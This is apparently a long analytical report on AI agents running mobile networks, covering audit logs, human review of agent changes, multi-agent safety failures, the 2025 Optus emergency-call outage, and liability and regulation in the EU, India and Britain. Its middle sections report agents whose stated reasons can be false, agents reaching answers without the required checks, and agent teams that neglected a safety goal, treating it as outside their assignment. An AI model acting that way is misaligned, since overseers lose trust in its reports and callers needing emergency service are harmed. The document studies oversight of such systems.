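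Automatic reversal can make errors less harmful, though it doesn't prevent them. Suppose an error occurs on 18 nights in 100, and monitoring software promptly detects and reverses it on 15 of them. The operator loses some of the energy savings on those 15 nights, and lasting harm is possible on the other three. Even a prompt reversal can't restore an emergency call that failed in the meantime.

If an agent's energy-saving changes cause problems, the fallback is to switch every cell back on. Some routers also undo a change automatically unless someone confirms it within a few minutes, which helps if the change has cut off the agent's access. Fault repair is harder to make safe because the previous configuration may be the faulty one, and other programs may since have made changes that depend on the repair.

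### What a log can prove

Pearce asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why it did it, or whether it stayed within its limits. A good log can show what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits, if the network's own software writes the log and the agent can't edit it. The log should include the approved goal and the result of every check, as well as the inputs, actions and model version that investigators need for any model.

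The agent's reasons are harder to prove because its own account of them, like any other explanation, can be plausible but wrong. A log can disprove a stated reason more easily than it can confirm one. For example, an agent may write that it checked the neighbouring cells' coverage. That statement is false if the log contains no such query, but finding the query doesn't show that the agent used the answer.

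An agent can find the right answer without investigating properly. Codex identified the root cause in 60 of the CTBench tasks, but in 47 of those it had not gathered all the evidence that the experts' solution called for. Yan and colleagues counted only exact commands on the right devices, so some of the 47 answers may rest on good evidence that the scoring missed. An engineer would have to read the log to tell which answers were lucky guesses.

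If an agent gives coverage as its reason for switching off 12 cells, engineers could test that reason by adding a gap to the coverage map and rerunning the agent. They should repeat the test several times, because a language model may answer differently each time. If the agent always switches off the same cells, coverage probably didn't determine its choice. Auditing the model's internal features might provide further evidence.

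Investigators need the same records to establish whether an agent caused an outage. In November 2026, systems at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere failed within days of each other. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) considers whether the cause was a coordinated attack, faster software changes or something people had overlooked for years. The timing does not show that AI agents were involved, let alone agents at a telecom operator. To trace a network outage to an agent, investigators would need a record of the agent's change, an account of how that change could cause the failure, and ideally evidence that service returned when engineers reversed the change.

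### Can one person check hundreds of changes?

If an agent proposes 300 changes during an engineer's eight-hour shift, the engineer has 96 seconds to review each one, without breaks. The experts in the CTBench study took 40 to 60 minutes per task, so one person could redo about ten diagnoses in a shift. Checking a proposal is quicker than diagnosing from scratch, but probably not the 30 times quicker needed to review all 300.

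If 99% of an agent's proposals are good, an engineer who approves everything will be right 297 times out of 300. That record would look like careful oversight, even though the engineer had missed all three bad ones. Long runs of good proposals also give people little reason to stay alert.

This isn't yet a problem everywhere. RAN Guardian took about 100 actions in its first month, or three or four a day, few enough for an engineer to examine each one properly. But the system has also identified 237,000 events for 2026, about 650 a day, which is too many to check by hand.

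Operators with many changes to review could require individual approval only for those that are hard to reverse or could affect emergency calls. For the rest, engineers would approve the goal and limits beforehand, then examine a random sample in depth. The operator could also insert a few deliberately faulty proposals, blocked from being carried out, and measure how many the engineers catch, because an approval alone doesn't show that anyone checked the proposal carefully.

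Engineers also need a way to stop the agent immediately and return control to ordinary software. The operator should practise this on a normal night, since a team that has relied on the agent for a year may struggle to run the network without it in an emergency.

### When every agent does its own job

RAN Guardian divides its work among several agents, and MINDR will do the same. Deutsche Telekom says MINDR's agents will jointly assess possible root causes to reduce false positives. But a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent.

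*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. None of the tasks involved telecom operations. The agents built a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records. They also built a news recommender and wrote consulting proposals. Each programming task had a safety goal and a business goal that no program could fully meet together, so the agents had to choose a balance.

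In the sepsis task, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In the recommender task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

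Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole and to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, and some treated it as outside their assignment. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the recommender task.

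Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. This is a reason for caution about MINDR's joint assessments, although those have a narrower purpose. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it.

A network could fail in a similar way. Suppose one agent switches off a cell to save energy while another lowers the power of the neighbouring cell to reduce interference. Each change is safe on its own, but together they leave a stretch of road without a signal, and neither agent has the task of keeping emergency calls working there.

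An operator could follow the study by making one agent responsible for emergency coverage and letting it reverse any other agent's change. This remedy is untested on networks, and the study's experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models. A lead agent built on the same model as the others could also miss the same problems, so the operator would still need a fixed coverage check that doesn't rely on a language model. The operator would also need a named person in charge, because an agent can't compensate a caller or answer to a regulator.

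## Who must answer when an AI-run network causes harm?

If an AI agent's change leaves a road without mobile signal, monitoring software may reverse it within minutes. Someone still has to explain what happened and compensate anyone who was harmed, and usually several people and companies contributed to the decision.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The general model, its training data and its updates | Results on general tests, but little about any one network |
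| Vendor | The network product built on the model, and its default limits | Its own tests, and faults that other customers have reported |
| Integrator | How the product connects to other equipment and programs | The settings at installation |
| Operator | Whether to install the product, what it may change, and when to switch it off | Live results, complaints and logs |
| Employee | One approval, alarm or complaint at a time | What the screen shows |
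| Regulator | Duties, investigations and penalties | Mostly what companies report |

One company can fill several of these roles. An operator that writes its own rApp, as Verizon has, is also its own vendor.

A failure is harder to explain when knowledge is split between the vendor and the operator. The vendor may know that its handover model failed for another customer, while the operator knows that complaints have risen in one district. Neither fact explains much without the other, and each company has a commercial reason not to share what it knows.

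### Many hands, and the nearest pair

When many people contribute to a system, no single contribution seems to match the harm, so each person can sincerely blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, called this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and inadequate testing all contributed. Nissenbaum argued that several people can be to blame for the same harm, and that software producers should have to pay even without proof of carelessness.

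Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so he concludes that blaming either would be unjust. The argument is stronger for a model that retrains itself on live traffic than for one that the vendor freezes between updates, because the operator can test each frozen version before installing it.

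In practice, someone is usually blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it tends to be the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. An engineer who has 96 seconds to approve each of an agent's changes could easily be blamed in the same way.

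In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argued that a responsibility gap opens only if people arrange matters so that nobody has to answer. An operator can know that a learned model will sometimes be wrong without predicting each decision. It installs the model anyway, decides how many cells the model may control, and keeps the savings. The law already treats employers this way. A delivery company pays when its driver carelessly runs someone over, though it couldn't have foreseen that particular accident.

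This reply is more useful for deciding who pays than who deserves blame. An operator that tested carefully and had bad luck has arguably done nothing wrong, which was Matthias's point. But a caller who couldn't reach an ambulance still needs an explanation and compensation. Under India's draft guidelines, operators would similarly be responsible even for AI they buy.

### Fourteen hours without emergency calls

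The Optus outage of September 2025 shows how these ideas work in a real network, although people, rather than AI, wrote, reviewed and carried out the change that caused it.

Optus had contracted out much of its network operations to Nokia. Nokia's engineers were upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of the network, and had finished 15 without trouble, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The next upgrade cut off most calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

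Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for the Optus board, found at least ten mistakes, which TelSoc sets out in detail. Firewalls of this type don't normally need isolating, and nobody had isolated one in the six previous upgrades, but an Optus engineer decided to isolate this one "to err on the side of caution". Isolating a firewall is safe only if someone also diverts the traffic, and Optus did not make this clear in its request to Nokia's operations centre in India.

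Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include a diversion, although a newer one had been used at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three peer reviews missed the omission. Nokia also rated the change as both urgent and "no impact", which meant it bypassed a deeper engineering review.

Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight on 18 September. Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most emergency calls did not, because each one needed a new registration and the phone had to work out where to try next. Optus had earlier cut a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 so that some Google phones could retry sooner after a failed call. Other Australian operators allowed 150 to 600 seconds, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. The shorter timer seems to have made phones less likely to reach a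 rival's network, so a fix for one emergency-call fault probably worsened another.

Of 605 attempted calls, 150 connected, 66 of them over other operators' networks. The warnings began almost at once:

| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after work began | A first alert | Nokia put it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | A second alert | Optus asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated |
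| After the change | Routine checks showed more calls failing | Nobody noticed |
| 10:13 a.m. to 2:11 p.m. | Five customers reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero | Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and didn't pass the reports on |
| 1:31 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service contacted Optus | Optus tested the number, declared a major incident at 1:51 and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 |

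Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failure in the affected states. Telstra, the rival operator that answers Triple Zero calls and passes them to the emergency services, saw nothing unusual either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra had no trace of the failed calls because they never reached it.

Early reports linked four deaths to the Optus Triple Zero outage. Optus later said police had told it that only two were linked, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, so nobody has officially established that a connected call would have saved either person.

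### Was it the engineers?

Schott wrote that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following procedure could explain the mistakes. Surfing Complexity, a blog on software failures, objects that this blames engineers without asking why their choices made sense at the time. The review lists locking the gateway as a mistake, although the engineer who did it was correctly following a procedure that three colleagues had approved. It also doesn't explain why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure.

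Engineers also missed planning meetings and misjudged the risk of the change, so the objection goes too far when it says that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process. Schott's review also criticised Optus's weak risk management. It found that internal audits had already identified many of the problems, but that the auditors lacked the standing to get them fixed. Morale at the offshore centre appeared poor, which may have discouraged staff from challenging errors. A report that named only the last engineer to work on the firewall would have left these management failures in place.

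Optus and Nokia also shared responsibility. According to a Reuters report published by RNZ (2025), Optus gave the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose and approved the wrong method. Schott suggested that Optus consider a more cooperative relationship with Nokia. By then Optus was already speeding up its plan to bring the work back in-house, with 150 new staff, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*.

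### What it has cost Optus so far

Optus's chairman, John Arthur, promised consequences "not just for junior people", according to the University of Sydney's *Heads to roll at Optus after Triple Zero outage* (2025). In December 2025 Arthur said these would range from financial penalties to dismissal, but did not say who would face them. Two senior executives left around then, but the announcement didn't link their departure to the outage, according to SBS's *Optus executives step down as triple-zero disaster fallout continues*. In May 2026 Optus (2026) said it "accepts full accountability". By then it had expanded automated test calls to Triple Zero and set up a team to monitor the service around the clock.

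On 30 July 2026 the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), sued Optus Mobile in the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of Optus Mobile's duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where Telstra takes over. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total, which is nearly half of Optus's A$550 million operating profit for the year to March 2026. Optus companies paid just over A$12 million in penalties for a November 2023 outage that also stopped emergency calls. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

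Any penalty would go to the government, not to the callers. In September 2026 a Senate inquiry recommended automatic compensation for people affected by outages and "substantial civil penalties" for operators that miss reliability standards, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026). The inquiry also criticised the regulator for slow reporting and weak powers to gather information. The recommendations are not law, and a separate government review of emergency-call legislation is due by March 2027, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review*.

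### The same night, with an AI component

In a hypothetical version of the same case, a network agent plans the upgrade. It writes the request, retrieves the 2022 procedure and locks the gateway. Three other agents review the plan, and a model that sorts alarms marks both alerts as side effects of planned work. Everything else happens as before.

Some of the evidence would be better than it is when a human engineer makes the decision. Schott could not establish why Nokia chose the old procedure, but an agent's log might show that its search returned both versions and that it opened only the older one. Investigators could also repeat the agent's planning, which they can't do with an engineer. They could restore the same model, instructions and network data in a test environment and run the planning stage 100 times. If the agent left out the diversion in 30 of those runs, the vendor would struggle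 to call the failure unforeseeable.

All this depends on someone having kept a reliable log and a copy of the model version in use at the time. If the vendor had replaced the model the following week without keeping a copy, investigators would know less than Schott did, because they couldn't interview the model.

The reviews would also need closer examination. If three reviewers each miss one omission in ten and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same omission one time in a thousand. But three agents built on the same model might all miss it almost one time in ten. Counting them as three reviews could then itself be a failure of care by the operator.

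| | As it happened | With an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's case against the operator | Turns on whether emergency calls connected | Essentially the same |
| Possible carelessness | Planning, reviewing, classifying and monitoring the change | Choosing, testing and supervising the agent, and giving it permission to lock a gateway |
| Vendor's role | Supplied engineers' work | May also have supplied a defective product |
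| Person most exposed to unfair blame | The engineer who carried out the procedure | The engineer who approved the plan or was on duty |

The regulator's case would change least. ACMA would not have to show how a neural network reached its decision, because the duties it describes concern the caller's access to the service. Such rules avoid most of Matthias's problem and give the operator a strong reason to find out what its vendor's software does.

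### Contract and negligence

A subscriber's contract with the operator is the simplest route to compensation, but it rarely yields much. Contracts commonly limit the remedy to a refund or a credit for lost service. On a plan that costs A$50 a month, that would be about A$0.97 for 14 hours without service. Many US operators also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

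Consumer law restricts contract terms that limit liability. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, and it must provide services with reasonable care and skill. But a provider can take reasonable care and a call may still fail to connect. A contract also mainly protects the person who signed it, who may be neither the person calling for help nor the person who needs it.

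An injured person can sue a company for negligence without having a contract with it. They generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a kind of harm the law recognises. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between strangers, so a shopkeeper who missed an order because a filter blocked a call would probably recover nothing.

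A model cannot be careless, so when an AI component causes harm, any dispute over care is about what the operator did beforehand. A court can ask whether the operator tested the model in the conditions where it failed, limited what it could change, and acted on warnings. Outsourcing complicates this because an employer normally answers for its employees' negligence but not automatically for an independent contractor's. A family suing an operator over a contractor's error would therefore want to show that the operator had made mistakes of its own, as Optus had.

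Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Suppose a network outage delays the ambulance for a man whose heart has stopped, and a prompt ambulance would have given him a 40% chance of survival. He would probably have died anyway, so under the usual test in England or Australia his family's claim fails, however careless the operator was. If the outage affected ten such patients, it would have caused about four deaths, yet none of the ten families could recover damages for the death. This is a good argument for regulatory penalties and automatic compensation, which don't require proof of what would have happened to one patient.

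Some places also shield operators from these claims. US federal law gives mobile operators at least as much protection from liability over emergency calls as their state gives local telephone companies.

### The EU starts treating software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI that a customer uses over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

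The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI, a court must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

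- *Disclosure.* Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- *Presumed defects.* The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
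- *Technical complexity.* If proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive is also firmer than negligence law often is when several parties share responsibility. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A vendor can't reduce what it owes by pointing out that the operator ignored the alerts.

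Applied to a network, the rules give uneven results:

| Event | Is the harm covered? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduler makes downloads slow for months | No | Poor service alone isn't damage |
| A spam filter blocks a clinic, which loses income | No | The loss is financial, and the clinic is not an individual |
| A translator reverses an instruction about tablets, and the patient bleeds | Yes, as an injury | A court may treat the wrong words as information, which is not a product |
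| An emergency call fails and the patient dies | Yes, as a death | The family must link the death to defective software and not just to a failed service |

The last case is arguable. The directive does not cover services as such, and carrying a call is a service. Under its recitals, internet access should not count as part of a connected product either. But the software that locked the gateway is itself a product, and people are surely entitled to expect that it won't cut off emergency calls. The vendor would reply that the illness killed the patient and the software only failed to bring help. No court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

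Free launched its call translator on 24 November 2026, about two weeks before the cut-off, so the launch version probably falls under the old directive. A later update that substantially changes the software could bring it under the new one.

Automating outsourced work could increase a vendor's exposure to liability under the directive, even if its software makes fewer mistakes than its engineers did. The directive may apply if the software leaves out a traffic diversion, but it does not apply if an engineer makes the same omission, because that is a faulty service.

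An operator that uses a vendor's AI is usually not the manufacturer, but it can become one by developing software for its own use or substantially modifying someone else's. If the operator is not a manufacturer, the family would have to sue the vendor under the directive and the operator under national law. The operator probably holds the logs, but the directive's disclosure rule applies only to defendants in a claim under the directive, so the family could not use that rule to get the logs from the operator.

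In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims, such as the one against the operator, easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's rules of evidence.

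### Who bears the loss in the end?

After one company has compensated the victims, it may try to recover the money from another. Contracts between vendors and operators largely settle this in advance. A vendor may promise to reimburse the operator for certain losses, usually up to a cap that is often tied to the vendor's fees. In the EU, such a cap cannot reduce what an injured person receives under the directive. Neither Optus nor Nokia appears to have said publicly how they will divide the cost of the 2025 outage.

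A cap on liability can weaken the vendor's reason to prevent harm. Suppose a yearly test costs the vendor €1 million and cuts the chance of a €100 million outage from 3% to 1%. The test saves €2 million a year on average, so it is worth running. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at €20 million, the vendor saves only €400,000 and has no financial reason to run it. The operator, which bears the other €80 million, saves €1.6 million and should be willing to pay for the test. But it will do so only if it knows about the risk, and it may not, because the vendor is the one that hears about faults in other customers' networks.

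Vendors have a fair case for some limit on their liability. Agarwal and Nene warn that weaknesses in AI-based equipment could cause very large outages in a market dominated by vendors. If one faulty update brought down ten operators at once, unlimited claims could bankrupt the vendor, and the operators would then recover little and lose the only company able to repair the software. A reasonable contract could cap liability for ordinary mistakes but remove the cap if the vendor knew of a fault and didn't warn its customers. It should also require the vendor to keep old model versions, because without them the vendor and operator may never establish whose mistake caused an outage.

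## What do regulators require, and which AI failures must be reported?

Regulators can make companies test an AI model before using it, supervise it while it runs and report its failures, whereas liability law mostly decides who pays after an AI component has done harm. The European Union imposes such requirements through a general law on AI, but the strictest parts of that law probably don't apply to most of the software that runs a radio network. India's telecom regulator has drafted guidelines specifically for operators, while Britain's relies on rules that apply whether or not a network uses AI.

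### When is network AI "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes most of its demanding duties only on high-risk systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". This infrastructure includes public phone and data networks, so an operator has to work out which of its AI systems are safety components.

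Under the Act's definition, a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. The second condition could cover a lot of network software, since almost any fault that stops an emergency call endangers someone. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is much narrower. It describes these components as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself but aren't needed for the infrastructure to work. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

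| AI component | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in an operator's data centre | Very likely | It protects the site, and the network could run without it |
| Scheduler or handover model | Probably not | The network can't function without one |
| Agent that switches cells off to save energy | Probably not | Its purpose is to save power |
| Monitor that detects lost emergency coverage and switches cells back on | Arguably | It protects people, and ordinary calls don't depend on it |
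| Intrusion detection | No | The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Spam filter | Probably not | Its purpose is to stop nuisance and fraud |
| Credit check for a phone contract | Yes | A separate entry in the annex covers creditworthiness |

The energy-saving agent is the hardest to classify because its purpose has nothing to do with safety, but a mistake could leave a road without emergency coverage. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court that gave the definition its plain meaning could classify the agent as a safety component after all. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline.

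Even a listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. A model that sorts alarms for an engineer might qualify. It could still cause serious harm if it dismissed a real warning, as Nokia did early in the Optus outage.

The provider of a high-risk system is the company that develops it and sells it or uses it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data, document the design, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer, usually the operator, must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

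An operator that writes its own rApp is both a provider and a deployer. It can also become a provider by using a general-purpose language model for a high-risk task, such as protecting emergency coverage, even if the model's developer never intended that use.

The Act's bans on a few practices have applied since 2 February 2025, its duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most of its remaining rules since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards weren't ready. They now appear to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, which include digital infrastructure. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. An operator could therefore install a coverage monitor in 2027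 and run it for years outside these rules if it made no major design changes.

### What can a European subscriber demand?

Even where network AI is high-risk, subscribers get fewer rights than people affected by most other high-risk systems, because Articles 27 and 86 exempt critical infrastructure. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

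If an operator uses AI to check a customer's credit and refuses them a phone contract, the operator must explain the decision if the customer asks, and must already have assessed the system's impact on people's rights. Oddly, neither duty applies if an AI safety component leaves a village without a signal.

One reason for the exemptions is that most infrastructure decisions concern a cell or a piece of equipment rather than a particular person. Another is that detailed disclosures could help an attacker. But an operator could still explain a decision about an area to the people who live there, and give the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence.

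The Act still gives subscribers two smaller protections. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. A deployer must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and this duty has no exemption for infrastructure.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally refuse to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an exception allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, they can usually ask for human review and contest the outcome. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

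In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to explain this. The same contrastive approach seems most useful to engineers.

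These rights suit a decision to disconnect or refuse a named subscriber. They are much less useful against a scheduler, which makes thousands of tiny decisions, none significant alone. They hardly apply when an operator switches off a cell, because that decision is about a mast rather than an individual subscriber.

The AI Act's transparency rules matter more for services that subscribers can hear. A company that uses AI to produce a deepfake, meaning synthetic media realistic enough that people could mistake it for the real thing, must disclose that it is artificial. A call translator that clones the caller's voice could fall under this rule, because the caller never spoke those words in that language.

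### What India's draft would require

On 30 October 2026 TRAI, the Indian telecom regulator, published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services. A licensed company would be accountable for the outcomes of its AI systems whether it built them, bought them or did both, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). An operator therefore could not answer a complaint by blaming its vendor. The draft applies to licensed companies, so a vendor's duties would presumably depend on its contract with the operator.

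*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) and *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* (Free Press Journal) give further details. The last column of the table below lists practical difficulties that the final guidelines would need to address.

| Subject | Proposed duty | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The board approves an AI policy that covers risk classes, approval of new systems, incidents, oversight, data and complaints | A company can have a good policy and ignore it |
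| Committee | A governance and safety committee, led by a senior executive, reviews AI systems at least once each financial year | Some models change every month |
| Risk classes | The operator rates each system high, medium or low, according to its importance to the network and business and its effects on consumers | Operators have a reason to choose a low rating |
| Checks before use | The operator checks that the system works correctly, reliably and fairly | A fairness check needs groups to compare and a limit on the gap between them |
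| Human oversight | Staff monitor systems and intervene through a mechanism set beforehand | Nobody can review a scheduler's decisions one by one |
| Records | The operator keeps central databases of AI incidents and of complaints about harm from AI | Few subscribers can tell that AI caused their problem |
| Incident reports | The operator grades incidents critical, high, moderate or low, and reports the first two grades to TRAI | TRAI has not defined the grades or set deadlines |

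The Indian risk classes would cover much more of the network than the EU's high-risk category. Kumar suggests that a system for managing traffic could be high-risk, because a wrong decision could disrupt service across an area, while a chatbot for routine questions might rank lower. The traffic system would probably fall outside the EU category. The Indian classes depend on how much damage a system could do. This makes more sense for networks, because software with no safety purpose can still cut off emergency calls.

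Without definitions of severity, serious failures could go unreported. Suppose an AI agent switches off the only cell in a valley for a night, and 200 people lose all service. If TRAI grades incidents by the number of subscribers affected, this one would be moderate or low and stay in the operator's own database. If TRAI grades them by possible consequences, it could be critical, because none of those people could call an ambulance.

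The complaints database has a similar weakness, because a caller whose connection keeps dropping will report dropped calls, not a faulty handover model. The operator would have to investigate ordinary complaints to find those involving AI. The Optus outage also showed that customers' warnings may never reach the right team.

In September, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, proposed asking whether staff can quickly override a wrong automated decision and whether services can continue if a function that depends on AI becomes unavailable, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). These would make good conditions for approving any high-risk system, because an operator can rehearse both situations and time the results.

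The draft is not binding. TRAI originally asked for comments by 27 November but has since extended the deadline, and it still listed the consultation as open in early December. It isn't clear what penalty, if any, would follow a breach of the final guidelines.

### How have operators and subscribers responded?

No major Indian operator seems to have published a formal response yet, but operators' earlier views suggest some resistance. When TRAI consulted on AI in 2022, the operators' association COAI (2022) stressed that AI was "still at a very nascent stage" in telecommunications and other sectors. RJIL (2022), which runs the Jio network, wanted TRAI to delay its recommendations until India had an advisory body and principles for responsible AI.

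Both arguments are weaker now. Business Standard notes that Jio and Airtel use AI at scale, particularly to identify customers and prevent fraud. India also has national AI guidelines, built on seven principles. TRAI says its draft is meant to apply them consistently in telecommunications, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). PIB's government summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), says the national framework puts innovation ahead of restraint and recommends setting up an AI Governance Group and an expert committee. Operators could cite that priority to argue against strict duties.

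Cost will probably be another objection. Baburajan (2026), in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, says operators may have to spend more on risk management, auditing, security and training, but gives no estimate.

Subscribers appear to want more than the draft offers. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reports a survey by LocalCircles, an Indian community platform:

- 88% wanted their operator to tell them when AI affects their service.
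- 74% wanted human review and a right of appeal in every case where an AI-based decision harms someone. Another 18% wanted human involvement at least in important decisions, such as blocking a service or closing an account.
- 66% wanted operators held responsible for AI errors.
- 58% were uncomfortable with operators using AI to analyse calls, messages and data, while 28% were comfortable.

The survey drew more than 88,000 responses from 322 districts, but 63% of respondents were men, and people who answer online surveys may differ from other subscribers. It also asked about principles without mentioning what they would cost. Human review of every harmful decision is feasible for disconnections but not for slow downloads, where an operator might not know that an AI decision had harmed anyone.

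### Ofcom's rules for any kind of failure

Britain has no general AI law, and its communications regulator, Ofcom, has not written separate AI rules for networks. Ofcom describes its regulation as largely technology-neutral, so operators can generally introduce AI without its permission, but they remain responsible for the result.

British law requires operators to take appropriate measures against "security compromises" and to tell Ofcom about any that significantly affect a network or service. The law defines the term to include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so a handover model that fails without any attacker can qualify. To judge significance, operators consider how long the problem lasted, how many people and how large an area it affected, and how far it disrupted users' activities.

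BT answers Britain's emergency calls and connects them to the police, fire and ambulance services. On 25 June 2023 a configuration error disrupted its system for more than ten hours, and nearly 14,000 call attempts failed. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million after finding that it had lacked adequate warning systems and that its instructions for switching to the backup were poorly documented. The error didn't involve AI, but if an AI agent managing the network had made it, Ofcom could have reached the same findings without establishing how the model worked.

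Under general rules, unlike AI-specific ones, companies can't avoid a duty by arguing that their software isn't AI, and callers get the same protection whatever caused the failure. But a regulator may learn little about AI. If three operators buy the same model and each reports an unexplained loss of service, Ofcom may not notice the connection unless it asks which software was involved. General rules also don't guarantee that anyone tests a model for unequal service before switching it on.

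### What is a telecommunications AI incident?

A reporting rule must define what to report, and Agarwal and Nene propose a definition for telecommunications. Avinash Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications, although the paper presents personal views. The paper may have influenced the regulator, TRAI, whose draft has a sentence about bias, model drift and adversarial attacks that follows one in the paper almost word for word.

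Under their definition, an incident is any event, circumstance or malfunction involving AI in a telecom network or service that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

1. disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
2. unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
3. bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
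4. harm to people, property or the environment

It makes no difference whether anyone intended the result. Agarwal and Nene's examples include a model that schedules software upgrades at busy times, one that gives different service according to handset brand, and one that restores service in the wrong order after an outage, so people with urgent needs wait longer. None of these is necessarily a cyberattack or a data breach, so rules for those problems may not cover them.

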